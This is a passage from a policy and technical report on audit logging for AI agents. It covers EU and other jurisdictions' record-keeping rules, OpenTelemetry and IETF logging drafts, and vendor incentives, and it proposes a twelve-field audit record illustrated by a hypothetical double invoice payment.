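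A's **purchasing agent** is also outside Annex III, which covers AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals but not AI that pays companies. B has separate duties as the supplier of a general-purpose model, but none requires it to log each call. Financial law requires the bank to keep payment records, so it would have its half of the evidence regardless of the AI Act. A and C would need to keep the invoice for their accounts, but not the messages between the two agents.

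A general-purpose agent can move between these groups. Suppose A's staff start using the purchasing agent to screen job applications. If A had bought the agent from a vendor, this change of purpose would make A the provider of a high-risk system, and A would have to ensure that the agent can log. The original vendor would have to give A information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. A vendor can therefore avoid this duty by adding a line to its terms, which would leave A responsible for logging in software that A can't change.

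Supervision will also be split between the AI Office and national authorities. Under the 2026 amendment, according to Orrick, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that run on a model from the same provider or corporate group. If Google sold a hiring agent based on Gemini, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a start-up's agent that did the same job using another company's model. National authorities have more reason to want a common format, because the AI Office will deal with a few large vendors and can ask each to explain its log.

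### Logs as evidence in product liability cases

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, manufacturers may have to disclose logs in lawsuits. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim for compensation plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

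The directive doesn't require anyone to keep a log, but it strengthens logging duties in other laws. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The recitals give the example of a product without legally required logging. A vendor who ignores Article 12 could therefore lose an injury lawsuit because of the missing log.

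It has no list of fields either, but it lets courts require a party to present its evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner", if the cost is proportionate. This is a sensible way to deal with obscure formats in a single case, because the firm that designed the log has to explain it.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they did not use professionally. If a coding agent wipes a customer's family photographs, the customer can sue the vendor and ask for its records, but a company whose database is wiped has to rely on its contract or on other law. Discrimination by a hiring agent does not qualify on its own, nor does A's loss of €18,400.

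A firm with no legal duty to log might also prefer to record little, because it can disclose only what it has. Courts can respond by presuming a defect where technical complexity makes the claimant's case excessively difficult to prove, but the claimant must still show that a defect is likely. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, with its own rules on disclosing evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

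### Rules outside the EU

None of the rules below sets a format for the log of an agent's actions, though several require records of some kind.

| Rule | Binding? | Records required | Fields or format |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and AI 800-4 | No | None | None |
| US lending rules (Regulation B) | Yes | Applications, and accurate reasons for refusals | None for logs |
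| California's rules on automated hiring | Yes | Data from the system, for four years | None |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Postponed before it took effect | Impact assessments, for at least three years | None for logs |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | Advice on monitoring | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Documents on safety measures for high-impact AI | None for logs |
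| China's Cybersecurity Law | Yes | Network logs, for at least six months | None in the law itself |
| India's cybersecurity directions of 2022 | Yes | Logs of all computer systems, for 180 days | Synchronised clocks |
| China's standard for labelling AI content | Yes | A label inside each generated file | Both |

In the US, the federal work closest to a standard for agents is an initiative that NIST launched early in 2026 to support industry-led standards and open protocols (Pillsbury, 2026). NIST asked the public how firms should audit agents' activity, keep their actions traceable and respond to incidents. It also published a concept paper on how to identify agents and limit their permissions. NIST AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after deployment, is also guidance. Pillsbury, a law firm, expects the work to influence purchasing requirements and supervisors, which is plausible given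 how the government's buying rules helped SCAP.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* points out that American bank supervisors' guidance on managing model risk, revised in April 2026, excludes agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". But older lending law still requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered, whether a person or an agent made the decision.

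This was quite demanding in the deployment the paper describes. One agent fetched documents, another reasoned about them and a third combined the results, but none of the agent frameworks produced a record that could support the reasons for a particular refusal. To produce one, the developers had to treat messages between agents, rather than calls to the model, as the main unit of audit evidence. A duty to explain outcomes can therefore force a firm to improve its logs even if the law doesn't specify which fields to record. But this works only where the law entitles someone to an explanation, and A's accountant has no such right.

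California's hiring rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep for four years the data that a hiring agent used and produced. An EU employer using the same agent might delete its logs after six months, before a rejected candidate has consulted a lawyer. California's separate law on the most advanced models requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but not to log what agents do.

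Asian governments have mostly covered agents with advice or general record-keeping rules. Singapore published a framework specifically for agents in January 2026, but it is voluntary. Japan's 2025 AI law doesn't require logging.

The rules most likely to apply to A's purchasing agent are cybersecurity rules that don't mention agents. India's directions require companies to keep logs of all their information and communications systems for 180 days and to synchronise their clocks with official time servers. A harness is such a system, so an Indian version of A would need a log whatever its agent was for. But the directions don't specify which details of a tool call to keep, so a log that recorded the time of each payment call but not the invoice number might well comply.

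China has gone furthest towards a fixed format, though for the simpler purpose of labelling AI-generated files. Since September 2025, a mandatory national standard has required providers to include a field called `AIGC` in each file's metadata, with named entries for whether AI generated the content, who produced it and the producer's own number for it. A government can evidently impose a schema on AI companies when it needs only a few values and knows in advance what they are. The label identifies where a file came from, so it would be little help in finding out why an agent sent the same payment twice.

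## The formats on offer for agents and what vendors gain or lose from them

A government that wanted to mandate a format for agents' logs in December 2026 would have six main candidates, none of them finished. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI have the most support from vendors but are still in development. Four are drafts that engineers have posted at the IETF, and the last is a record that the software company JFrog designed for code written by agents.

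### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry already supplies the transport that Claude Code and Gemini CLI share, and its semantic conventions add agreed names and definitions for the fields. According to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an article by the database company Greptime, a working group began work on the conventions for generative AI in April 2024. The group started with model calls and later added agents and tools.

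Under these conventions, the run in which A's agent paid invoice 4471 twice might produce this trace:

```
invoke_agent purchasing-agent
├── chat model-b
├── execute_tool pay_invoice
├── chat model-b
├── execute_tool message_supplier
├── chat model-b
└── execute_tool pay_invoice
```

The `invoke_agent` span covers the whole task, each `chat` span covers a call to B's model, and each `execute_tool` span covers a tool call. A's accountant could see immediately from the span times that the agent had called the payment tool twice, seven minutes apart.

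The trace might be less helpful if A's harness had re-sent the payment automatically. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) explains that the span for a model call should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries. An engineer can then see how long the user waited. But if a harness treated payments the same way, the original payment and the repeat would share one span, and the repeat would not be visible.

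OpenTelemetry calls fields "attributes". Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists 32 of them for the span that invokes an agent:

| Level | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Required | 2 | The operation and the model's provider |
| Required under some condition, often "when available" | 12 | The agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation's identifier, the type of error |
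| Recommended | 14 | Tokens used, the model that replied, settings that control how random its output is |
| Only if the user opts in | 4 | Messages to and from the model, its standing instructions, the tools it could use |

An engineer can use these to find out why an agent was slow, expensive or erratic. But none of the 32 attributes records who the agent acted for, what permission it used or what approval it received. The `execute_tool` span has a field for the arguments that determine a tool call's effect, but that field is also opt-in.

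Holloran gives three good reasons for leaving content out by default. Prompts contain personal data, they are often too large for the systems that store spans, and a monitoring vendor probably controls access less strictly than the customer controls its own database. A customer who wants the content can put it in the span. For production systems, the conventions recommend keeping it in separate storage, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference in the span.

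The part of the conventions covering the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, would help A and the bank most. Under it, the agent sends its trace identifier with each request, as Claude Code does when tracing is on, and the server records its own span under the agent's. If the bank had taken payments through an MCP server and both firms had followed the conventions, A's accountant could have given the bank one identifier and asked for everything recorded under it. But the bank might prefer to discard identifiers from outside its own systems, and nothing obliges it to keep them.

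### Why there is no stable version to cite

The conventions have changed with every recent release. The first five rows of this table come from Greptime, which was writing in May 2026.

| Version | Main changes for generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | A new way to record conversations, and `gen_ai.system` becomes `gen_ai.provider.name` |
| 1.38 | Results of quality evaluations, definitions of tools |
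| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| 1.40 | Retrieval of stored documents, tokens read from a cache |
| 1.41 | The tool's name becomes part of the span's name, and new fields count the tokens spent on reasoning |
| 1.42 (June 2026) | The conventions move to a separate repository |

OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions to a new repository so that they could change independently of its other conventions, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). The new repository still had no official release on 21 August. The old web page now holds only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, and nobody maintains the text there. On 4 December, Holloran found that everything in the new repository was still marked "Development", which means names can change. So no stable version exists, and in May Greptime could find no public timetable for one.

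A law that copied the conventions too early would lock in names that OpenTelemetry later dropped. A law based on version 1.36 would require firms to write `gen_ai.system`, but the current version calls for `gen_ai.provider.name`. Both names will remain in use for some time, because OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep its old names by default, so that customers' dashboards don't break, and to switch only when the user asks. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, does this and adds many fields of its own that begin with `openclaw`.

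### The drafts at the IETF

Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, and the IETF does not endorse a draft by publishing it. Each draft carries a notice that people should cite it only as "work in progress", and it expires after six months unless its authors replace it. Two of the four drafts below are marked "Standards Track", but that is only the status their authors hope for. All four are individual drafts, meaning no IETF working group has adopted them.

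*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) describes a file that holds a whole session, with entries for the user's messages, the model's replies, each tool call with its input and output, and the model's reasoning where available. A digital signature makes later changes detectable. The format is intended to let other developers translate existing agents' logs into it, so vendors would not have to change what they store internally.

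Their approach is almost the opposite of OpenTelemetry's, because their main aim is to keep the content. In the double payment, such a file would have preserved the error message that B's model received and what the model wrote next, which might well have been enough to tell whether it decided to pay again. But the file records only one agent's conversation, so A's file would still not contain the bank's record of the payment.

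*Agent Audit Trail*, by Sharif (2026) of the company CyberSecAI, proposes a stricter record with twelve compulsory fields. Each record must state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. A record written before the action can show that a check took place, whereas one written afterwards can only describe what happened. The result of an action must be recorded as "success", "failure", "timeout", "denied" or "escalated". A's harness could then have written "timeout" instead of "false", which would have removed the contradiction between A's log and the bank's, and the accountant would have known that the money might have moved.

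Other parts of Sharif's draft would suit other vendors less well. One compulsory field gives the agent's "trust level" on a five-step scale from a separate specification called MCPS, and firms that don't use MCPS would presumably enter the lowest level every time. The legal references also need checking. The draft is dated 19 August 2026, after the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but it still gives 2 August 2026 as the date they apply. It also relies on a requirement for "recognized standards" that legislators left out of the AI Act.

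The proposal that best fits A's situation is an architecture rather than a format. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) starts from the premise that the user, the agent and the outside service should each record their own part. Kuehlewind works at Ericsson and Birkholz at Fraunhofer SIT, a German IT security research institute. The parties pass along a shared "audit context" containing a trace identifier, references to earlier events, and the identities of the agent and whoever it is acting for. The bank would be a proper second writer, because it would record the request as it arrived rather than as A's agent reported it.

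The draft uses purchasing and payments as examples, and notes that ordinary logs show that a payment happened without linking it to anyone's intention or approval. It suggests that the existing web standard for passing on trace identifiers could be a basis, but would still have to be extended to cover identity and permissions. The draft's sample records are only illustrations, and it lists specifications that the IETF might write.

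*Agent Runtime Telemetry System* is by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. It describes collecting data at the network gateway and inside the agent, then joining the two sets with a common trace identifier. Inside the agent, the software must record every tool call's parameters, results, status and number of retries.

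Most of the CAICT draft concerns running a service efficiently, with long lists of measures for tokens, delays, processor use and estimated costs. It also requires the gateway to support sampling, which means keeping records of only some requests. A 1% sample is fine for estimating the average delay, but it would probably have missed both of A's payments.

| | A payment's arguments | Link to other records | Status on 5 December 2026 |
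|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | Only if the user opts in | Trace identifier, if both firms pass it on | In development |
| Birkholz and colleagues | A place for the full input and output | Identifiers for the session and its entries | This version expired on 29 August |
| Sharif | Prefers hashes to the values themselves | Identifiers for the session and the previous record | Expires on 19 February 2027 |
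| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Examples only | Shared audit context | This version expired on 19 November |
| CAICT | Required | Common trace identifier | Expires on 7 January 2027 |

JFrog, whose software stores and distributes other companies' code packages, has a narrower aim. Its process-evidence record links the agent sessions behind a piece of code to the change they produced. If a fault appears weeks later, an engineer can trace the faulty change back to the session. The bank that added a case number to every tool call gave its auditors a similar starting point. Birkholz and colleagues include an optional field for the code version for the same purpose. Coding agents suit this method because programmers already give every change an identifier.

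### What it costs to change formats

Harness makers have little reason to rename their fields just for consistency, because their customers have built dashboards and alerts on the old names, and every change breaks some of them. Anthropic's own products follow the standard unevenly. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, tells its users that traces from the Claude Platform already follow OpenTelemetry's conventions. Claude Code uses some of the standard field names, but its spans still begin with `claude_code`, and customers have to convert them. Since the same company makes both products, the difference is due more to history and priorities than to competition.

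Adapting a new product also takes work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes how engineers must find suitable places in the software to collect data, match its operations to the conventions, test the result and keep it working as the software changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. If this works well, vendors would have less reason to object to the cost of a mandatory format, but regulators would also have less need for one, because they could get their converters cheaply.

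Monitoring vendors gain from common field names because they can support many agents with one piece of software. They lose some of their hold on customers, who can leave more easily, though that helps a small vendor trying to win customers from a large one. For now, vendors accept many names. To identify the user an agent acted for, Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* checks seven field names in order and takes the first that has a value. Three of them include the names of other companies' monitoring products. The value is unverified, so Redpanda uses it only to label and filter conversations.

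### Who pays for a longer log

Many monitoring vendors charge by the volume of data they receive, so they earn more from longer records. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026) notes that Anthropic lists no charge for exporting Claude's traces but that the customer's monitoring service may charge for receiving them.

Recording conversations is expensive mainly because the harness sends the whole conversation again with each model call. Suppose a task takes 20 calls and each step adds 4 kilobytes of text. The last call contains 80 kilobytes, but the 20 calls together contain 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 840 kilobytes. A firm that ran 100,000 such tasks a day and recorded every call in full would record 84 gigabytes a day, which would cost $42 at an illustrative price of $0.50 a gigabyte.

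The recipient, amount and invoice number of a payment take up perhaps 200 bytes. If each of the 100,000 tasks included one payment, recording these values would cost about one cent a day. Pricing by volume is therefore a reason to leave out whole conversations, but it can't explain why the arguments that determine a tool call's effect are missing. Privacy is a better explanation, since software that records arguments can't reliably detect which ones contain personal data. A harness maker could address most of that concern by letting customers choose individual tools or arguments to record.

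### What vendors would rather not record

Model developers have a reason to keep reasoning out of logs, because a competitor could use the text to train its own model. OpenAI mentioned competitive advantage when it decided to hide the full reasoning of its first reasoning model in 2024. Anthropic's guide to telemetry in its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, describes a setting that records the complete requests and responses exchanged with the model, except for its extended thinking, which Anthropic removes. OpenTelemetry's version 1.41 suits this arrangement because it lets a customer record how many reasoning tokens it paid for without seeing them.

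This puts vendors at odds with some auditors. Birkholz and colleagues quote guidance from the payment-card industry that logs should, where possible, be enough to audit "the prompt inputs and reasoning process" behind an output. Model developers would strongly resist a law that required reasoning in the log, and such a requirement might not be worth pursuing. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent's visible reasoning may differ from the reasoning that led to its actions. A record of an action, such as A's agent sending €18,400 to C, reveals no comparable trade secret.

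Liability can push a vendor to record either more or less. A detailed log can become evidence against the firm that kept it. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. OpenAI later had to hand over a sample of 20 million. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from this that it should record less.

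But a firm can also use a log to clear itself. If B had recorded that its model requested only one payment, B could show that the fault lay elsewhere. A firm has to decide what to record before it knows whether it will be at fault, so its best choice depends on how often it expects to be wrongly blamed and on what courts do when records are missing. The EU's presumption against manufacturers who withhold evidence or break logging rules makes it riskier to record little, but it would not apply to a loss like A's.

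### What customers ask for

Customers want common formats. Greptime cites a 2026 report by Elastic, a search and monitoring company, in which 89% of organisations using OpenTelemetry in production rated vendors' compliance with it as "critical" or "very important". The figure probably exaggerates general demand, because organisations that have already adopted a standard will want vendors to support it, but monitoring vendors still have to sell to these organisations.

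Deployers mostly want to fix and run their own systems. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) advertises tracing for debugging, improving agents with data from real use, and tracking usage across an organisation. It also suggests that customers review an agent's traces before giving it more access, which is closer to auditing. A deployer needs operational information every day but may need evidence for a dispute once a year or never, and this is likely to affect what it asks vendors to build.

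The people who most need the evidence are often not the vendor's customers. When a hiring agent rejects an applicant, it is the employer who chose the agent and pays for its monitoring. C had no say over A's harness either. Neither the applicant nor C can switch to a vendor with better logs, so they could lack the records they need even if competition between vendors worked perfectly. That is a stronger reason for a law than the inconvenience of having several formats.

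### The email logs that Microsoft sold separately

Cloud platforms can also make money from logs by charging extra for the more useful entries. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a Microsoft signing key they had obtained to forge the tokens that give access to mailboxes. They read the email of senior officials, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The State Department discovered the breach through log entries called `MailItemsAccessed`, which show when someone opens a message. Microsoft charged extra for these entries at the time, so an agency on its standard plan would not have had them.

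About a week after the breach became public, following talks with CISA, Microsoft announced that standard customers would get detailed email-access logs and more than 30 other kinds of log data at no extra charge. It also extended the default retention period for these customers' logs from 90 to 180 days. By February 2024, eight months after the breach was discovered, the extra logs were available to every federal agency that used Microsoft's audit service, whatever its plan. That year, a government review board recommended that all cloud providers include a minimum set of audit logs in their normal service.

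No law required Microsoft to do this. It acted after a public embarrassment, under pressure from Congress and one of its largest customers. This suggests that government can get better logs by bargaining, at least from a company that depends on government business. The timing is less encouraging, because Microsoft had been able to produce these entries for years but changed who received them only after cabinet-level email was stolen.

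A standard format would have made no difference here, because all of Microsoft's customers already got their logs in the same format. The cheaper logs lacked the necessary entries. Microsoft's own records were also incomplete. It said that it no longer had logs with specific evidence of the key's theft, and it still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key when the review board later reported.

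The agent vendors are in a somewhat better position than Microsoft was. Anthropic does not charge for recording tool arguments or full conversations, and a customer can send them to any of several competing monitoring services. But recording is off by default. The accountant who needs last month's tool arguments is no better off than if Anthropic had charged for recording, because turning it on today does not recover them.

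### How far vendors will agree without a mandate

The evidence that vendors will converge on their own has become much stronger in 2026. On 14 October, Anthropic began a public test of traces that follow OpenTelemetry's conventions, though no law required it to. The test includes software for seven programming languages. The announcement links to instructions for a dozen monitoring services, including Datadog, Splunk and Grafana, and any other tool that accepts OpenTelemetry data can also receive the traces. OpenTelemetry seems unlikely to disappear as CEE did, because it has the free code and the support from large platforms that CEE lacked.

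Convergence is slower than the shared names suggest, even for performance data. Holloran points out that OpenAI's token count for a prompt includes cached tokens, which are parts of the input that the provider has already processed, while Anthropic's count excludes them. If two identical prompts each contain 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them cached, OpenAI reports 10,000 and Anthropic reports 1,000. Software that copies both numbers into `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` will make the Anthropic call look a tenth of the size. The conventions define the field as the total, so following them correctly means adding the cached tokens back. Mistakes are still easy to make, even though vendors and customers have a strong interest in getting this right because it affects their bills.

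For auditors, the defaults matter more. Digital Matters describes two ways a customer can collect Claude traces. A setting in Anthropic's console covers any software that calls the model, and includes tools that Anthropic runs, such as web search, but not tools that run in the customer's own software. Anthropic's programming kits do include the customer's tools, but only if the customer's software is built on those kits. Digital Matters recommends starting with the console and its default setting, "Metadata only". If A had done only this, its trace would have shown every call to the model, with its duration and tokens, but no span for `pay_invoice`.

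Records of identity have a similar gap. The Agent SDK labels its records with the credentials of the service that runs the agent. If that service acts for a thousand people, the log does not show which person each action was for unless the developer adds a label. Anthropic explains how to add one, and a careful developer can do it in a few lines. Redpanda's seven field names suggest that many developers have added labels in different ways.

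The two purposes conflict most clearly over sampling. OpenTelemetry recommends setting certain fields when a span starts, so that software can use them to decide whether to keep the trace. These fields include the operation, the provider and the model, but not a payment's amount or recipient. A firm that keeps one trace in twenty would save most of its monitoring bill and still get good estimates of speed and cost, but it would lose 95% of its payment records unless it made an exception for them.

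Engineers and auditors share some needs, such as following a request from one system to another. Vendors are already building trace identifiers into MCP for this purpose, without any auditor asking. Tool names, errors, agent versions and times are useful for debugging and will probably become standard too. A regulator that mandated its own names for these fields now would mostly duplicate work that vendors have good reasons to finish.

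Vendors have much less reason to agree to record who an agent acted for, what permission it had, who approved an action and which arguments decided its effect. The conventions make the arguments optional, and their published list for agents has no field for the other three, so every vendor could adopt the finished conventions in full and still leave out all four. Waiting for a stable version makes sense for field names, but it will not produce fields that nobody in the working group needs for debugging.

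## Choosing the minimum fields

A legislator who wants to require the fields that vendors leave out must first decide which ones. Each extra field takes up storage, exposes more personal data and gives vendors another reason to object, but a list can also be too short. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a record can satisfy the letter of a logging duty and still not support human oversight.

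### From questions to fields

A sensible way to choose is to list the questions that an investigator must answer about an agent's action, and require only the fields that help answer them. There are about seven:

1. Which agent acted, and in which version?
2. For whom did it act?
3. Under whose permission?
4. What did it do, and to what?
5. When?
6. What was the result?
7. Which task was the action part of?

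The list leaves out why the agent acted. Software can observe the answers to these seven questions as the agent acts, but investigators have to infer a model's reasons afterwards, usually from several records.

A short proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) can be used to test whether a field is needed. If two different histories leave identical records, and a claim is true in one but false in the other, any method that reads only those records must give the same verdict on both. It will therefore be wrong about one of them unless it declines to answer. The test is whether deleting a field would leave two histories with the same record but different answers to one of the seven questions. The field stays in the standard unless nobody can think of such a pair.

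The number of tokens fails this test. Without it, an investigator may not be able to tell an expensive run from a cheap one, but can still tell who acted, what they did and what happened. The minimum set also leaves out the settings that control how random a model's output is. Vendors will record both anyway for their own reasons.

The test is only as good as the list of questions. American regulators added the 737's rudder parameters to flight recorders after crashes led investigators to ask about the rudder. Agents will also raise questions that nobody anticipated, so somebody has to keep revising both the questions and the fields.

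### What the published lists contain

The most developed short list for agents comes from Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft by engineers from six companies, including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. It covers how agents prove their identity and obtain permission. Every audit event must record at least:

1. the agent's authenticated identifier
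2. the user or system it acts for, if there is one
3. the resource or tool
4. the action requested, and whether the system allowed it
5. the time and a correlation identifier
6. any risk assessment that influenced the decision
7. any later withdrawal or reduction of access, and its cause

WIMSE, the IETF working group on how programs identify themselves to one another, has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and renamed it draft-ietf-wimse-aims. It is now further along than the IETF's four drafts on agents' logs, but it is still a work in progress. Zhao and colleagues, working from the adopted version of September 2026, still count seven minimum fields. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), a separate IETF draft, notes that the list leaves the format of the record to implementers, and proposes a signed record to fill that gap.

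Other lists differ considerably. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends seven fields to its cloud customers. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software that looks for gaps in firms' compliance with the EU AI Act, treats six fields as mandatory. Those six are an interpretation, since the Act has no such list for high-risk systems in general. The table relies on VDE's summary for ISO/IEC 24970, the unfinished international logging standard.

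| Question | Kasselman and colleagues | ISO/IEC 24970 draft | OpenTelemetry | AWS | *ComplianceAtlas* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent and version? | Agent | Component | Agent, its version and the model | Agent | AI system |
| For whom? | User or system, if any | User, where privacy permits | – | – | Operator |
| Under whose permission? | Only whether the system allowed the action | – | – | – | – |
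| What, and to what? | Tool or resource, and the action | The operation, if it failed | Tool, with arguments only if the user opts in | Type of operation | Reference to the input, and the output |
| When? | Time | Time | Start and end | Time | Time |
| What result? | – | Errors, retries and recovery steps | Type of error | Outcome | Output |
| Which task? | Correlation identifier | – | Trace, conversation and tool call | Trace and session | Link between input and output |
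| Other items | Risk assessment, later changes to access | Severity and impact of errors | Tokens, model settings | Decision rationale | Risk flags |

All five lists include the time and some identifier for the software, but none requires a reference to the permission the agent used. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that the AI Act requires firms to be able to reconstruct the chain of authorisation for high-risk agents. Article 12 of the Act never mentions permissions, but if the paper is right, a firm could follow any of these lists and still break the law.

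The gaps reflect who each list is for. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* argues that OpenTelemetry is written for developers rather than auditors. The IETF list favors auditors. It covers access decisions well but doesn't require the result of the action, so A's harness could leave out the timeout that started the trouble with invoice 4471.

### The missing arguments

Zhao and colleagues criticise a different omission in the IETF list, which requires the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. They note that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, already asks developers to log these arguments.

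Under the IETF list, A's record of the first payment would show that the purchasing agent, acting for a specific employee, asked the bank's payment service to run `pay_invoice` at 09:14:05 and that the system allowed the request. The record of the second payment would differ only in its time and correlation identifier. Neither record would show that both payments were for the same invoice.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) defines two measures that are useful for choosing fields. *Action Coverage Rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and *Record Fidelity* measures whether each entry keeps enough fields for someone to reconstruct the action. A log that lists every database query without its arguments has high coverage but low fidelity.

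In the draft's defence, it is about identity and permission, and arguments often contain personal data. It also describes "transaction tokens", short-lived permissions tied to the details of one transaction. Those details can include the amount, so a firm that used the tokens would already have it in a structured form. But the draft says firms must be able to reconstruct an agent's behaviour afterwards, and they can't do that for a payment without knowing who received how much. The criticism seems right, and adding one item to the list would answer it.

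Other lists also omit the arguments. The sample audit event in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has twelve fields for a request from one agent to another, including both agents' identifiers and the scope of the caller's permission, but none for the arguments. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) records more than most, including both the call the model proposed and the exact parameters the software used. These can differ if, for example, a person corrects the amount before approving a payment.

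### A core of twelve fields

The twelve fields below follow from the seven questions. They are a proposal that no standards body has agreed to. Their meanings matter much more than their names.

| Field | Type | Meaning | Where the value comes from | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `time` | Date and time with time zone | When the log's writer sent or received the request | The writer's clock | Puts events in order |
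| `agent_id` | Text | One deployed agent | The deployer's identity system | Separates one agent's actions from another's |
| `agent_version` | Text | The release of the harness and its settings | The harness | Ties a fault to a release |
| `model_version` | Text | The exact model that requested the action | The model provider's reply | The model can change while the harness stays the same |
| `on_behalf_of` | Text | The person, firm or system the agent acts for | The login or schedule that started the task | Several people may share one agent |
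| `permission_ref` | Text | The issuer and number of the approval for the action | The system that grants permissions | Lets an investigator look up what someone allowed |
| `action` | Text | The tool or operation | The tool call | Identifies what the agent did |
| `target` | Text | The system that receives the request | The harness | Shows whose log to ask for next |
| `arguments` | Named values | The values that decide the effect | The request as sent | Separates one payment from another |
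| `outcome` | One of four words | Succeeded, failed, refused or unknown | The receiver's reply, or its absence | Shows what the writer knew about the result |
| `action_id` | Text | One requested action | The sender creates it and the receiver copies it | Matches two firms' records of one action |
| `task_id` | Text | The whole task | The first harness creates it and others copy it | Gathers the steps of a task |

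The schema version and the name of the firm that wrote the log apply to every record in a file, so they can go at the top. Withdrawing a permission, the seventh item on the IETF list, is a separate action and can have its own record.

**Agent identifiers** should never pass from one agent to another. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an IETF draft from Anthropic, makes this a rule for platforms that run many agents for each customer. If a company retired its purchasing agent and gave the identifier to a hiring agent, an investigator might mistake the two for one agent.

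**Model versions** need care because a harness often requests a model by a general name and the provider chooses the exact release. JFrog's record for code written by agents, described in *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), has one field for the model requested and another for the model used. In the paper's example, a request for `claude-opus-4-8` goes to `claude-opus-4-8-20260701`. The core needs to record the model used. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that developers of hiring systems also ask whether their logs identify the versions of outside components, which makes sense because an employer doesn't control when those change.

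**Permission references** should identify a permission without containing it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an access token's identifier or hash, because a thief who found the complete token in a log might be able to use it. They also say that when a user clicks "approve" in the agent's own window, the agent must still obtain a grant from the authorisation server, the software that issues permissions.

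In a hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent emails a document to a press address after someone confirms the action in its chat window, but the authorisation server has no grant for that recipient and document. An auditor who saw only the agent's log might accept the confirmation as approval. Many small firms have no authorisation server, so for them the field could point to an approval in the purchasing system. That is weaker evidence, but an investigator can still look it up. Permissions that pass between firms are harder to record. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) argues that existing systems were designed for one organisation and a few handovers, and do not adequately express authority that agents pass on to one another.

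Someone also has to decide which arguments to record as effect-setting. A workable rule is to include an argument if changing it would change what happens outside the agent. The payee and amount of a payment qualify, but the number of seconds to wait for a reply does not. The text of an email also qualifies, but because it is long and private, the record may have to contain a hash or a reference to a stored copy instead.

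The **action identifier** stays the same when a harness repeats a request, but each attempt gets its own record. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) gives every attempt a new identifier instead. That makes single attempts easier to find, but an investigator needs another value to link repeated attempts at the same request.

### The double payment with every field present

Here is A's record of the first payment:

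```
{
  "time": "2026-11-06T09:14:05+01:00",
  "agent_id": "firm-a:purchasing-01",
  "agent_version": "harness-3.8.2",
  "model_version": "model-b-2026-10-01",
  "on_behalf_of": "firm-a:employee-212",
  "permission_ref": "firm-a-finance:grant-5580",
  "action": "pay_invoice",
  "target": "bank:payments",
  "arguments": {
    "invoice": "4471", "payee": "firm-c",
    "amount": "18400.00", "currency": "EUR"
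  },
  "outcome": "unknown",
  "action_id": "a-901",
  "task_id": "t-77"
}
```

The accountant at A asks the bank and C for every record with the task identifier `t-77`. She knows to ask them because they appear as targets in A's own log. Together the three logs contain these records, all of them about invoice 4471:

| Time | Log | Action | `action_id` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:05 | A | `pay_invoice` | a-901 | unknown |
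| 09:14:06 | Bank | `pay_invoice` | a-901 | succeeded |
| 09:16:30 | A | `message_supplier` | a-902 | succeeded |
| 09:19:40 | C | `send_invoice` | c-318 | succeeded |
| 09:21:05 | A | `pay_invoice` | a-903 | succeeded |
| 09:21:06 | Bank | `pay_invoice` | a-903 | succeeded |

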